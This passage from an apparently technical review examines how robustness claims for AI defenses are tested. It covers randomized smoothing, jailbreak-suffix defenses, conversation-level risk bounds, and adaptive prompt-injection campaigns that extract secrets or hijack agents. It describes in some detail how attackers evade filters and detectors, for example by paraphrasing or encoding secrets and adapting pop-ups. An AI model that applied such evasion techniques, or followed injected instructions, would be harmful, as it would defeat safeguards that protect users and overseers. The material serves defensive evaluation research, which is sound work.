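However, a fixed seed stops only exact repeats. An attacker can get another chance by changing the input slightly, even if the noise stays the same. In the tests by Hughes and colleagues, altered copies of a request worked far more often than identical ones, so fixing a chatbot's seed would do little against the more effective attack.

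### If the attacker learns the seed

Lucas and colleagues also ran attacks that used the fixed noise to compute their changes, as an attacker who had learned the seed could. Smoothing was about as robust with fixed noise as with fresh noise once each vote used at least five copies. A defense based on an energy model, which nudges a noisy input toward more typical images, also did almost equally well with either.

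The exception was diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, ideally along with any adversarial change. Robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise (later attacks lowered this), 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two patterns used in turn. Three patterns matched fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the noise removal, not the randomness. Even so, using one fixed pattern raised the attack's success rate from 12% to 33% of images, so the randomness either gave real protection or weakened the attack used in the test.

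The result for two patterns gives some reason to suspect that the attack was weak. If the defense uses each pattern half the time, an attacker could ignore one pattern and succeed in at least half of the 33%, leaving robust accuracy at 83.5% or less. The attack left it at 83%, so access to the second pattern barely helped. Perhaps changes that work against one pattern seldom work against another, or the attack worked poorly when the noise changed between steps.

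A known seed also invalidates the guarantee that smoothing offers, because the attacker can tune an input to those particular noisy copies. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, show what it takes to avoid such losses in general. They prove that a majority vote over enough random values, drawn once and then fixed, is nearly as robust as the randomized original, even if the attacker knows all the values. This covers inputs that the original gets right by a clear margin whatever the attacker does. The number of values that guarantees this is

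(100/η²) × log(|*A*|/δ),

where η is the margin, |*A*| is the number of altered inputs the attacker can choose from, and δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky draw. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 color values, each of which the attacker can set to 17 levels, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 87 million values.

Far fewer fixed filters were enough in the experiment. A vote over 11 fixed random filters had a robust accuracy of 63.0% under a standard attack called PGD, compared with 62.5% for a vote over 30 fresh ones. But each fixed filter had its own trained network, which may account for the difference. Both versions were also more accurate under AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that is normally stronger, than under PGD, so the attacks may not have been working properly.

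A developer could also compute the noise from the input and a secret key. Repeating the same input would then give the same answer, and the attacker could not work out the noise in advance. But changing a single pixel would still produce new noise.

### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

The strongest attacks on image classifiers use gradients, which show how to change each pixel to make an error more likely. These attacks adjust the image over many small steps. If the defense draws new noise at each step, the gradients point in inconsistent directions, and the attack may miss a change that would cause an error. The tester then reports high robustness only because the attack was weak.

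The standard remedy is *expectation over transformation*, a method that Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. Instead of increasing the classifier's loss (a measure of its error) for one random draw, the attacker increases the average over *K* draws:

(1/*K*) × [loss(*x* + *d*, *r*₁) + … + loss(*x* + *d*, *r*ₖ)].

Here *x* is the image, *d* is the change, and each *r* is one draw of the defense's random numbers. Averaging 100 draws reduces the noise in the gradient by a factor of ten. Carlini and colleagues warn defenders not to rely on having a large number of possible draws, since a change that succeeds against a moderate number of draws often succeeds against new ones too.

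They also recommend that the tester fix the randomness to a single value and run the attack again. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty and the tester should repair it. Once it succeeds, the tester gradually restores the randomness and checks that the success rate falls. This check can expose a broken attack, but passing it does not show that the attack is strong against the fully randomized defense.

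An attack that follows the averaged gradient of a mixture can miss changes that would fool one of its classifiers. Earlier tests of the mixtures that Dbouk and Shanbhag broke had computed the average over both classifiers exactly, so noisy gradients don't explain why those tests missed the weakness. Suppose an attacker can make a change of length at most 1. A change of length 0.9 in one direction fools classifier A, and a change of length 0.9 at right angles to it fools classifier B. The averaged gradient points between the two, and a change of length 1 along that diagonal moves only 0.71 in each direction, which fools neither. Attacking A alone would succeed whenever the defense picks A. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack therefore goes through the classifiers one by one and keeps a change only if it does not raise the mixture's overall accuracy.

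Simple arithmetic could have shown that the attack was weak. Their mixture used its first classifier about 90% of the time, and an attack on that classifier alone left it with 45.7% accuracy. Under that attack, the mixture's accuracy would be at most 0.9 × 45.7% + 10%, or about 51%, even if the second classifier never made a mistake. The averaged attack left 61.1%, so it was weaker than an attack that ignored the second classifier. The original figures from Pinot and colleagues have a smaller discrepancy of the same kind, with a reported accuracy of 55% against a limit of about 54%.

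Lucas and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a randomized defense to also test a deterministic version, partly because testers can check that version by brute force. Their method searches a grid of images that differ from the original in one to six directions. They demonstrated it on a deterministic defense already known to hide useful gradients. Of the vulnerable images that any method found, the grid search found 95%, while a single run of a gradient attack found 63%. On an undefended model the gradient attack found 92%, so the defense had mostly made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

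## What does a statistical certificate guarantee?

A certificate is a guarantee, proved under stated assumptions, that a model's behavior stays within a bound. Some certificates cover every input in a set, including untried attacks, and others cover the average over a distribution of inputs. A statistical certificate relies partly on random samples, so it has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

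### Randomized smoothing

The best-known certificate is for randomized smoothing, which smooths any image classifier by taking a vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* for Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The tester certifies a label in four steps.

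1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label. (In the first batch, the winning label's share may be high by luck.)
3. Compute a lower confidence bound *p* on the label's true share, using the exact binomial method with a 0.001 chance of error.
4. If *p* is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise certify the label within a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

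The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. No change smaller than the radius can alter the smoothed classifier's label. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a change to the image moves the whole cloud by the same distance. In the worst case for the defender, the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to this movement and gives the candidate label to everything on one side. If a share *p* of the original cloud lies on that side, the boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) away from the image. More than half of the cloud stays on that side until the attacker has moved it that far.

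The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier or how the attacker finds the change, so it covers adaptive attackers who know the classifier's weights and the noise distribution, as well as attacks not yet invented. For a single image, this is claim 3, with the size of the change as the attacker's budget. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from *p* alone.

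The number of samples limits the radius. If all *n* copies get the same label, the lower bound on that label's share is 0.001^(1/*n*), which gives the following radii.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on the share | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ |

A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. Adding more noise enlarges the radius without more copies, but it makes the images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labeled 67% of ordinary photos correctly, and 49% of photos had both a correct label and a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% of photos had both a correct label and a certified radius of at least 3. For scale, a radius of 1 allows an attacker to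 change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

### False certificates

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. A test set of 10,000 images may have about ten false certificates, and nobody can tell which ones. A tester who wants all 10,000 certificates to hold can lower the allowed error to one in ten million per image. The chance of any false certificate is then at most 0.1%, and the largest possible radius falls only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

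The 0.1% also applies to each run separately. An attacker who can have the same image certified 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate.

### The classifier in the theorem and the one in use

The theorem describes an ideal classifier that averages over all possible noise, while a real one takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photo, but only 0.15 seconds to label one with a vote of 100 copies.

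The difference matters most near the edge of the radius. Suppose 99% of an image's noisy copies get the right label, so the radius is 2.33σ. Changing the image by 95% of the radius can lower that share to 54.6%. The ideal classifier still returns the right label, as the theorem guarantees, but a plain vote of 101 noisy copies will be wrong about one time in six. An attacker who submits the altered image ten times has about an 85% chance of at least one error. Lucas and colleagues found the same weakness with unaltered images, and an attacker can make it much worse while staying inside the certified radius.

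Cohen and colleagues reduce this risk by having the classifier abstain when the vote is close, which limits the chance of returning a label other than the ideal classifier's to 0.1% per attempt. An attacker can then force it to abstain most of the time, which may be enough to disrupt a service. The classifier also abstains on some ordinary photos, 12% when it votes over 100 noisy copies and 1% when it votes over 10,000. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the right label keeps a clear lead. In the example, guaranteeing that label at least 70% of the noisy copies would shrink the radius from 2.33σ to 1.80σ.

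### A stable label can be wrong

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that people read too much into certificates. A certificate guarantees that nearby images get the same label, but the label may be wrong. A classifier that gave every image the same label three times out of four would earn a certificate for every image but be useless. Researchers avoid this problem in tests because they know the right labels and count only correct predictions. In use, nobody knows the right label, and an attacker may have altered the image before it reached the classifier, in which case the certificate may apply to the attacker's label.

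Cullen and colleagues also point out that attackers can use a certified radius to learn where not to search, so they advise showing certificates only to trusted users. The guarantee covers only the kind of change that its radius measures. Rotating a photo slightly can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, so the result can fall outside a radius that measures pixel changes, even though people still see the same object.

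### Fragile suffixes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) replaces random characters in a prompt, since text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. The defense makes, say, ten copies of the prompt, changes a tenth of the characters in each, and runs the model on all ten. A judge classifies each answer as harmful or harmless, and the user gets an answer from the majority group. The method targets attacks that append a suffix to a harmful request. The suffix is a string of odd characters found by computer search, and it often stops working when a few characters change.

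The guarantee assumes that the suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that it fails if at least *k* of its characters change and works otherwise. The defense's success rate can then be calculated by counting the ways random changes can fall in the suffix. If a 240-character prompt ends in a 100-character suffix, changing 24 random characters changes ten in the suffix on average. With *k* = 8, about 86% of copies changed this way disable the attack, and a vote of ten copies stops it 99.9% of the time.

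This guarantee is much weaker than the one for images because it assumes that the attack's suffix is fragile. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee covers every change within the radius, but Robey and colleagues' covers only fragile suffixes, and an attacker can search for a sturdier one. The result is therefore claim 1, about an attack whose fragility somebody has measured.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that even ordinary suffixes rarely meet the assumption. As they changed more characters, the attack's success rate declined gradually and did not drop to zero. For one attack on Llama 2 with random replacements, their fitted curve levels off at 1.3%. They therefore allow a suffix to keep working with probability up to ε after *k* or more changes. In their example, *k* is 6 and ε is 5%, so the attack fails on at least 93% of copies. They recommend ten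 copies to stop it 95% of the time, though by their formula three copies would stop it 98.6% of the time.

Both figures are probably too optimistic, because Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from an average over many attack prompts. Suppose one suffix in 20 survives any number of changes and the others survive none. The average is still 5%, but an attacker who has that one suffix will succeed every time, however many votes the defense takes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the defense's random changes.

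Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, do without *k*. They prove that a vote of *N* copies stops an attack with probability at least 1 − ε (where ε is now the accepted chance that the vote fails) if each copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2*N*)).

For ten copies and ε = 5%, the bound is 89%. The paper calls the bound tight, but an exact binomial calculation gives about 70%. For 100 copies at the same ε, the paper's formula gives 62%.

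The refusal probability for each copy has to be above one half, however many copies the defense uses. Below that, voting helps the attacker. If 40% of copies lead to a refusal, a vote of 100 copies raises the attack's success rate from 60% to about 97%. Whether the condition holds depends on the attack, so the theorem gives a guarantee only about the attack that was measured. It cannot support claim 3 unless someone shows that the condition holds for every possible attack.

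### Covering every short change

Two other methods make no assumption about fragility. One is erase-and-check, which *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) describes and tests. It deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and passes every version to a safety filter. If an attacker has added a suffix no longer than the limit, one of the versions is the original harmful request. The defense therefore catches such prompts at least as often as the filter catches plain harmful requests, whatever the suffix contains. This guarantee is claim 3 for attackers who can only add a short suffix.

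The other method applies the reasoning of Cohen and colleagues to text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies a detector that labels prompts as harmful or safe. One version hides each token with probability β before the detector reads the prompt. If an attacker has replaced *d* tokens, all of them are hidden with probability β*ᵈ*, which leaves nothing to distinguish the altered prompt from the original. The share of noisy copies that the detector flags can therefore fall by at most 1 − β*ᵈ*. Suppose β is 90% and the detector flags every noisy copy of the original request. More than half of the copies will still be flagged after any six replacements, since 0.9⁶ is about 53%. But this requires a detector that can recognize a harmful request with about nine tenths of its tokens hidden.

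The certified distances are small. With noise that replaces tokens at random, a detector based on GPT-4o was safe against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. When attackers could change only a region at the end of the prompt, a detector based on Llama 3 reached 6.41. Chen and colleagues also attacked whole models with 20-token suffixes, a length at which the certificates guarantee nothing. Most of the non-randomized defenses they tested dropped to 0% robustness, but three randomized ones still scored 62 to 88%. They suspect that the randomness hampered the attack and that the true robustness is much lower, so these scores are probably too high.

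The certificate also covers only the detector. The same mathematics applies in principle to whether the model's answers are harmful, but Chen and colleagues think useful certificates of that kind are hard to obtain.

### Do real attackers stay within the limit?

A limit on the size of changes makes some sense for images, because an attacker may need the altered image to look normal. But someone who wants a harmful answer from a chatbot has no reason to stay within six tokens of any particular prompt, and can rewrite the whole request as a story or a role play. A length limit is more realistic when an attacker can write only in a restricted space, such as a form field, though most fields hold far more than six tokens.

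Pratap and colleagues tested this with 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, on six open models. The average ASR was 13.3% without a defense and 15.2% with SmoothLLM, a difference well within chance. With erase-and-check it was 13.2%, whether the defense deleted up to 10, 30 or 50% of the prompt. The filter always flagged either all the shortened versions of a prompt or none, so removing a suffix never exposed the request. These results don't contradict either theorem, because fluent prompts fall outside the assumptions of both.

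The choice of model mattered far more than the defense. Without a defense, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while the other two complied with 24 and 56. But when Pratap and colleagues spread the attacks over four conversation turns, with a monitor in place, the average attack success rate was 42.1% and all six models failed at least once.

### Certificates over conversations

Another type of certificate specifies a distribution of inputs rather than a limit on changes. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to bound the probability that a conversation leads to a dangerous answer. The team started with 68 harmful goals, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote questions on related subjects, and the team kept 100. They then linked questions that were similar in meaning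 but not nearly identical, to map how a conversation might move from one question to the next.

Each sampled conversation has five questions, which the team drew in one of four ways:

- at random, with a 20% chance of placing a jailbreak text before each question
- along a random path of linked questions
- along such a path, but ending on a question close to the harmful goal
- along a path that tends to move toward the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses

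For each goal and each way of drawing questions, the team sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and computed an exact two-sided 95% interval for the probability of a dangerous answer. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds across goals, in percent, for the first and last ways of drawing questions.

| Model | Weapons: random with jailbreaks | Weapons: reacting to refusals | Cybercrime: random with jailbreaks | Cybercrime: reacting to refusals |
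|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5–14 | 0.5–14 | 0–7 | 0–7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–11 | 0.1–11 | 3–21 | 20–47 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3–21 | 10–34 | 9–31 | 32–61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21–49 | 15–40 | 37–66 | 39–68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55–82 | 21–49 | 72–94 | 54–81 |
| Mistral Large | 55–82 | 45–74 | 65–89 | 57–83 |

Conversations revealed risks that single questions missed. For DeepSeek-R1, 157 of the 160 lower bounds for cybercrime exceeded the share of single questions that drew a dangerous answer by more than five percentage points. Nova Premier's low figures come largely from built-in filters that block risky content.

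Even when none of 50 conversations produces a dangerous answer, the upper bound on the probability of one is 7%, which is high for help with weapons. The study contains 1,632 intervals, so about 80 of them could miss the true value. The intervals also don't account for GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large, the two models with the worst results, also helped to write the questions, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

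### A different distribution gives a different answer

These certificates support claim 2 only for the distribution that the team chose. For cybercrime, Claude Sonnet 4's interval rose from 3–21% to 20–47% when the questions followed a path instead of being random, even though both methods used the same 100 questions for each goal. For weapons, DeepSeek-R1's interval fell from 55–82% to 21–49% because it was vulnerable to the jailbreak texts. Longer conversations generally raised the bounds for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude. Under the method that reacts to refusals, the interval for gpt-oss was 32–61% for cybercrime but 0.5–14% for a third category, other illegal activities.

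None of these distributions describes ordinary use, in which most conversations are harmless and the rate would be far lower. They don't describe a skilled attacker either. The fourth method adjusts after refusals, but it follows a fixed rule that nobody revised after studying the model, and it uses only the 100 prepared questions. *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, an article for general readers by some of the same researchers, criticizes existing benchmarks for lacking confidence bounds on worst-case risks in conversation. The new bounds apply to an average, so they don't bound worst-case risks either.

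The lower bounds also apply to the worst case. If conversations drawn from a distribution succeed at least 72% of the time on average, at least one of them must succeed at least 72% of the time. A high lower bound therefore refutes claim 3 for any attacker who can ask the same questions. But claim 3 can't be established by a low upper bound, because the average can be low even when a few conversations always succeed.

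## Why can a defense pass fixed tests and fall to an adaptive attacker?

A confidence bound applies to the distribution of attacks that the testers sampled. An adaptive attacker revises each attempt based on the model's earlier responses, so later attempts come from a different distribution, which the attacker chose because it looked more promising. Even a correct bound can therefore be a poor estimate of this attacker's chances.

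Let *h*ₜ be the chance that attempt *t* succeeds, given that all earlier attempts failed. The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ), with *n* = *N*.

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ is the special case in which every *h*ₜ equals *p*. Suppose 3,000 fixed attacks all fail, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.1% on the success rate. If that bound held for every attempt, an attacker would succeed within 500 attempts at most 39% of the time. But suppose an adaptive attacker starts with a 0.002% chance of success, far below the bound, and gains 0.002 percentage points with each attempt. The chance reaches 0.2% on the 100th attempt and 1% on the 500th. This attacker succeeds within 500 attempts 92% of the time.

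The attacker's own failures are also weak evidence of robustness. After *n* failures in a row, the rule of three limits the average of *h*₁ to *h*ₙ to about 3/*n*, but it puts no limit on the next attempt. Even an average of 3/*n* gives a campaign of *n* attempts a 95% chance of success. So one failed campaign, however long, shows only that the same attacker starting afresh would succeed less than 95% of the time. Counting the campaign as a single trial, as Kaur advises, gives the same figure.

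Software testers met this problem earlier, in *fuzzing*, which looks for bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs. Some fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new parts of the code and build on them, so their chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for fuzzers without such feedback substantially understate the remaining risk, so an engineer who trusts them may stop orders of magnitude too early. The paper instead bounds the risk by the chance that the next input reaches new code, but language models have no agreed counterpart to code coverage. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests making predictions during the testing campaign and comparing them with what happens next, which would carry over to language models more easily.

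### Campaigns of 500 rounds

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran unusually long attack campaigns in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, instructions that contained three secrets, and had a second copy of the model try to extract them. (The paper calls this prompt injection, but it is closer to a jailbreak.) The attacker sent ten prompts per round. A fixed rule scored each response from 0 to 1 by searching it for text from the instructions, and the attacker used the five best prompts to develop the next round. A campaign ended after 500 rounds or at the first critical leak, meaning a response that scored at least 0.9 by revealing all three secrets.

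None of the five defenses in the table had a critical leak in a first test of 25 rounds, but all of them did in the longer campaigns. The last column shows the 95% bound that someone would have calculated just before the leak by treating rounds as independent trials.

| Defense | Round of first critical leak | Bound per round just before |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of incoming prompts | 39 | 7.6% |
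| Security rules in the instructions | 49 | 6.1% |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | 3.5% |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 | 1.2% |
| Security rules before and after the instructions | 277 | 1.1% |

Each round has ten attacks, so the bounds per attack are about a tenth as large, or 0.12% and 0.11% for the last two defenses. Neither rounds nor attacks are independent trials, because each round builds on the one before.

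The table doesn't prove that the attacker's chances rose. With a constant chance of one in 277 per round, the first success would still have taken 277 rounds on average. Each campaign also stopped at its first critical leak, so a success always follows the last clean round, whatever the rate.

The minor leaks are better evidence. The last defense in the table had a leak rate of 0.4% in the 25-round test and 3.8% over 277 rounds. The paper describes this rate as a share of rounds, but 0.4% of 25 rounds is a tenth of a round, so it must be a share of attacks. If the rate were a constant 3.8%, a test of 250 independent attacks would have a leak rate of 0.4% or lower less than once in a thousand times. The real probability is higher, because leaks come in bunches when an attacker refines a prompt that partly worked, but a rising rate is still the more likely explanation.

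### The filter that leaked nothing

One defense, a short piece of ordinary code that blocked any response containing text from the instructions, had no leaks. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks without a leak against this filter, alone or combined with the other defenses, though the six campaigns of 5,000 attacks they describe add up to 30,000. Either number would put the leak rate per attack at or below 0.02% if the attacks were independent. But there were only six campaigns, and the failure of all six is compatible with up to a 39% chance that a new campaign succeeds.

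We can trust the filter more than that to block exact copies of the secrets. The code compares two pieces of text, and no prompt can change this comparison, so anyone who reads the code can see that it will block every exact copy, even from attacks nobody has tried. If the code is right, claim 3 holds for exact copies, and the 15,000 attacks mainly check the code for bugs.

The result is very weak evidence about any other kind of leak. Like the filter, the scoring rule looked for exact text, so a secret that the model paraphrased, encoded or spelled out letter by letter would have passed the filter and counted as a failed attack, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker also learned from these scores. Every attack against the filter scored zero, so the scores could not help the attacker improve its attempts or steer it toward encoded leaks. Several members of the team work for a company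 that sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its product, which is another reason to want a test with a better scoring rule.

All the other defenses combined, without the filter, also lasted 500 rounds. They leaked fragments of the instructions in 23 of 5,000 attacks but no secrets. This was a single campaign, so by itself it is weak evidence.

### How much does adapting add?

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that defenses do well on fixed attacks because most of them check whether text looks like a known injection. An attacker can change how the text looks without changing its purpose. They compared fixed and adaptive attacks on two small open models, using the most successful attack of each kind against each defense. On one model, the average ASR over trials rose from 21.7% with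 fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Across both models, the average increase was 15.8 percentage points.

Part of that increase may come from the choice of cases. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones, which took more resources to run, covered a "vulnerable subset" of 40. If those 40 were easier to attack than average, the ASR on them would have been higher even without adaptation. A rate of 42% measured on 40 cases also has a standard error of about eight points, and picking the highest of six such rates biases the result further upward.

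Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* by starting from the same pages in the fixed and adaptive tests. They placed deceptive pop-ups on copies of real websites and let an attacker revise them for up to ten rounds using feedback from the defense. The attacks succeeded about 80% of the time before revision, because most of the defenses barely worked, and about 92% of the time on average afterward. Adapting added 11 percentage points for one type of agent and 14 for the other.

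The increase was much larger for the defense that had looked best. Its ASR rose from 15.9% to 80.6% on one type of agent and from 24.3% to 78.3% on the other. Nearly all of its alarms had come from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity. That property happened to coincide with the attacks in the fixed test, but it has nothing to do with the attack itself, and an attacker can easily change it.

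Retraining on known attacks can make a detector rely on a new coincidence. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on their attack pages, which cut the attack success rate on the unrevised pages from around 90% to zero. But the detector also raised alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other. They report no test in which an attacker adapted to the new detector.

Even a different set of fixed attacks can expose a defense. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) replayed attacks from a public contest on models that had not been part of it. A model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection had an attack success rate below 5% on standard benchmarks but 32% on the contest's attacks, even though nobody had tailored them to that model.

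### Success as a function of budget

The most informative result of an adaptive test is a curve of the share of goals achieved against the number of attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives two points on such curves for seven models. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and their best results, with at most 320 queries to the target per scenario. In each of the 100 scenarios, it tried to make the target take an action unrelated to the user's task.

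The most robust target was Gemini 4 Argon. With the same model as the attacker, it resisted in 87% of scenarios at 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. The next best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell from 34% to 10%. Yet when testers replayed attacks that people had written in a public contest, recent Gemini models had an ASR below 1%. The two tests also differ in ways other than adaptation. The actions in the adaptive test were mostly harmless, so a model that had learned to spot harm had fewer signs of an attack to detect, and Google had switched off the defenses that normally surround its models.

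The two points for Gemini 4 Argon show no sign that the attacker's success rate was falling. The attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios within the first 150 queries, and in 21 of the other 87 with at most 170 more queries. At a constant success rate per query, it would have succeeded in about 13 of those 87. With only 34 successes in total, the increase could be due to chance, but a tester who stopped at 150 queries would have missed most of the successes.

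Other attacks slow down quickly. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, an attack that revises its prompts in steps achieved 247 of its 477 successes against Fable 5 on the first step and was producing few new ones by the third. The study concludes that the model's deeper refusals are stable. But the attack succeeds on easy goals first, so the average success rate among the remaining goals can drop even while the attacker gets better at each one. A decline over a few steps is also weak evidence of what hundreds of rounds would achieve.

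The type of attacker also affects how quickly success rises with the number of queries. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes OpenAI's automated attacker, compares an attacker that made many separate tries with one that revised its attack after each response. Success rose with more queries for both, but the attacker that revised its attack needed fewer.

Researchers summarize these curves in different ways. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) borrows survival analysis from medicine and plots the share of harmful requests for which no attack strategy has yet succeeded. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports how much computation an attacker needs to reach a chosen level of risk. If an attack doesn't reach that level within the compute budget, the paper records the amount as infinite, which readers should take to mean "more than the testers used".

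### What does a failed attack prove?

A failed attack is good evidence that a defense works only if the attacker would probably have beaten a weak defense, as the likelihood ratios for clean results showed. Kaur notes that developers routinely build models with a known weakness but almost never report how often their red team finds it.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a routine check for attacks on image classifiers. They plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it.

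1. Take an image and make many altered copies, some well within the permitted size of change and some exactly at the limit.
2. Keep the defended network except for its last layer, and train a new last layer that gives the copies at the limit a different label from the rest.
3. Run the original attack on the modified network.

Every copy at the limit is now an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The original tests of 11 out of 13 published defenses failed this check. In one case, the attack found a planted example for only 4% of images because of a mistake in the code. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the mistake and let the attack run longer, it found one every time. The same attack then cut the real defense's robust accuracy from 60% to 1% or less.

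Two flawed tests passed the check anyway. One used a sound attack but aimed it at the wrong label, which the check can't detect. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore advise reporting the success rates of both random guessing and the attack.

Success against an easy target can also mislead people testing language models, as Kurakin and colleagues' results show. With 150 queries, three of their attackers succeeded in 83 to 89% of scenarios against an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which makes them look skilled. Against Gemini 4 Argon, all three failed in all 100 scenarios. Anyone who treated those scenarios as independent trials would have put the success rate below 3%, but the strongest attacker succeeded in 13% with the same number of queries.

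Testing the attackers on a harder target would have given some warning. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the three weaker attackers succeeded in 18 to 30% of scenarios and the strongest in 69%, a much wider gap than on the older model. Testers should therefore calibrate their attackers on a target nearly as strong as the one they want to make claims about. A developer could also train a copy of the defended model to be vulnerable to one particular approach, give it to the red team without revealing the approach, and report how often the team finds it.

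The attacker's skill also affects comparisons between defenders. When Deep and colleagues tested three models without added defenses, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. But each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have been a stronger defender, a weaker attacker or both.

### Independent teams

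Giving the same attacker more time is no substitute for adding different attackers. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an automated attacker's prompts for each kind of harmful behavior became 37 to 39% less varied over 12 rounds, while its success rate stayed above the starting level. The cause is uncertain, because some of the drop in variety came from changes in prompt length and the experiment had no comparison group. But an attacker that keeps returning to what worked can easily miss other kinds of weakness, and its success rate may level off while the defense still has many weaknesses.

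The *LLMail-Inject* contest shows how much teams differ. Over two phases, 839 people tried to plant an instruction in an email that would make a simulated assistant send a message. They knew which defenses were in use and could try as often as they liked. In the first phase, fewer than 1% of 370,724 submissions succeeded. But on the level where attackers had to steal information, with GPT-4o mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried beat a text classifier, 32% beat a judge model and 17% beat all the defenses at once. Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer to measure the share of teams that succeeded, because the share of submissions depends heavily on where teams spent their effort.

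Teams that eventually beat the text classifier made an average of 89 failed submissions first, with a standard deviation of 426. For the judge model, the average was 506 and the standard deviation 948. If every submission had the same chance of success, regardless of team or level, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average. The much wider spread means that some teams or levels were far from typical, so the average is a poor predictor of how many submissions the next team will need.

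A developer who hired one such team to test the full set of defenses would have had an 83% chance of seeing the team fail to break them. Five teams would all have failed 40% of the time, and the developer would have needed 17 for a 95% chance of at least one success. These figures assume that the teams work independently. Teams that use the same tools or have read the same papers will tend to miss the same things.

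### Attackers have limits too

Attackers have limited time, money and access, so a defense doesn't need to survive an endless search. A developer can instead claim that attackers of a stated skill, who know how the defense works and stay within a stated budget, succeed with probability below *p*. Testers can support this claim by sampling if they count each whole campaign as one trial and the campaigns resemble those of the attackers they worry about. Ten independent campaigns without a success would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 26% on the success probability, and 59 would give 5%.

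The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states such budgets in dollars. It estimates what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak that works on at least a chosen share of the requests in a field. The cost is roughly the price per attempt, times the number of candidate jailbreaks the attacker must try, times the number of attempts made with each. In this estimate, a careful attacker keeps the last number low by first trying each candidate on eight requests and fully testing only the promising ones. Leaving out this shortcut would make the defense look more expensive to break than it is.

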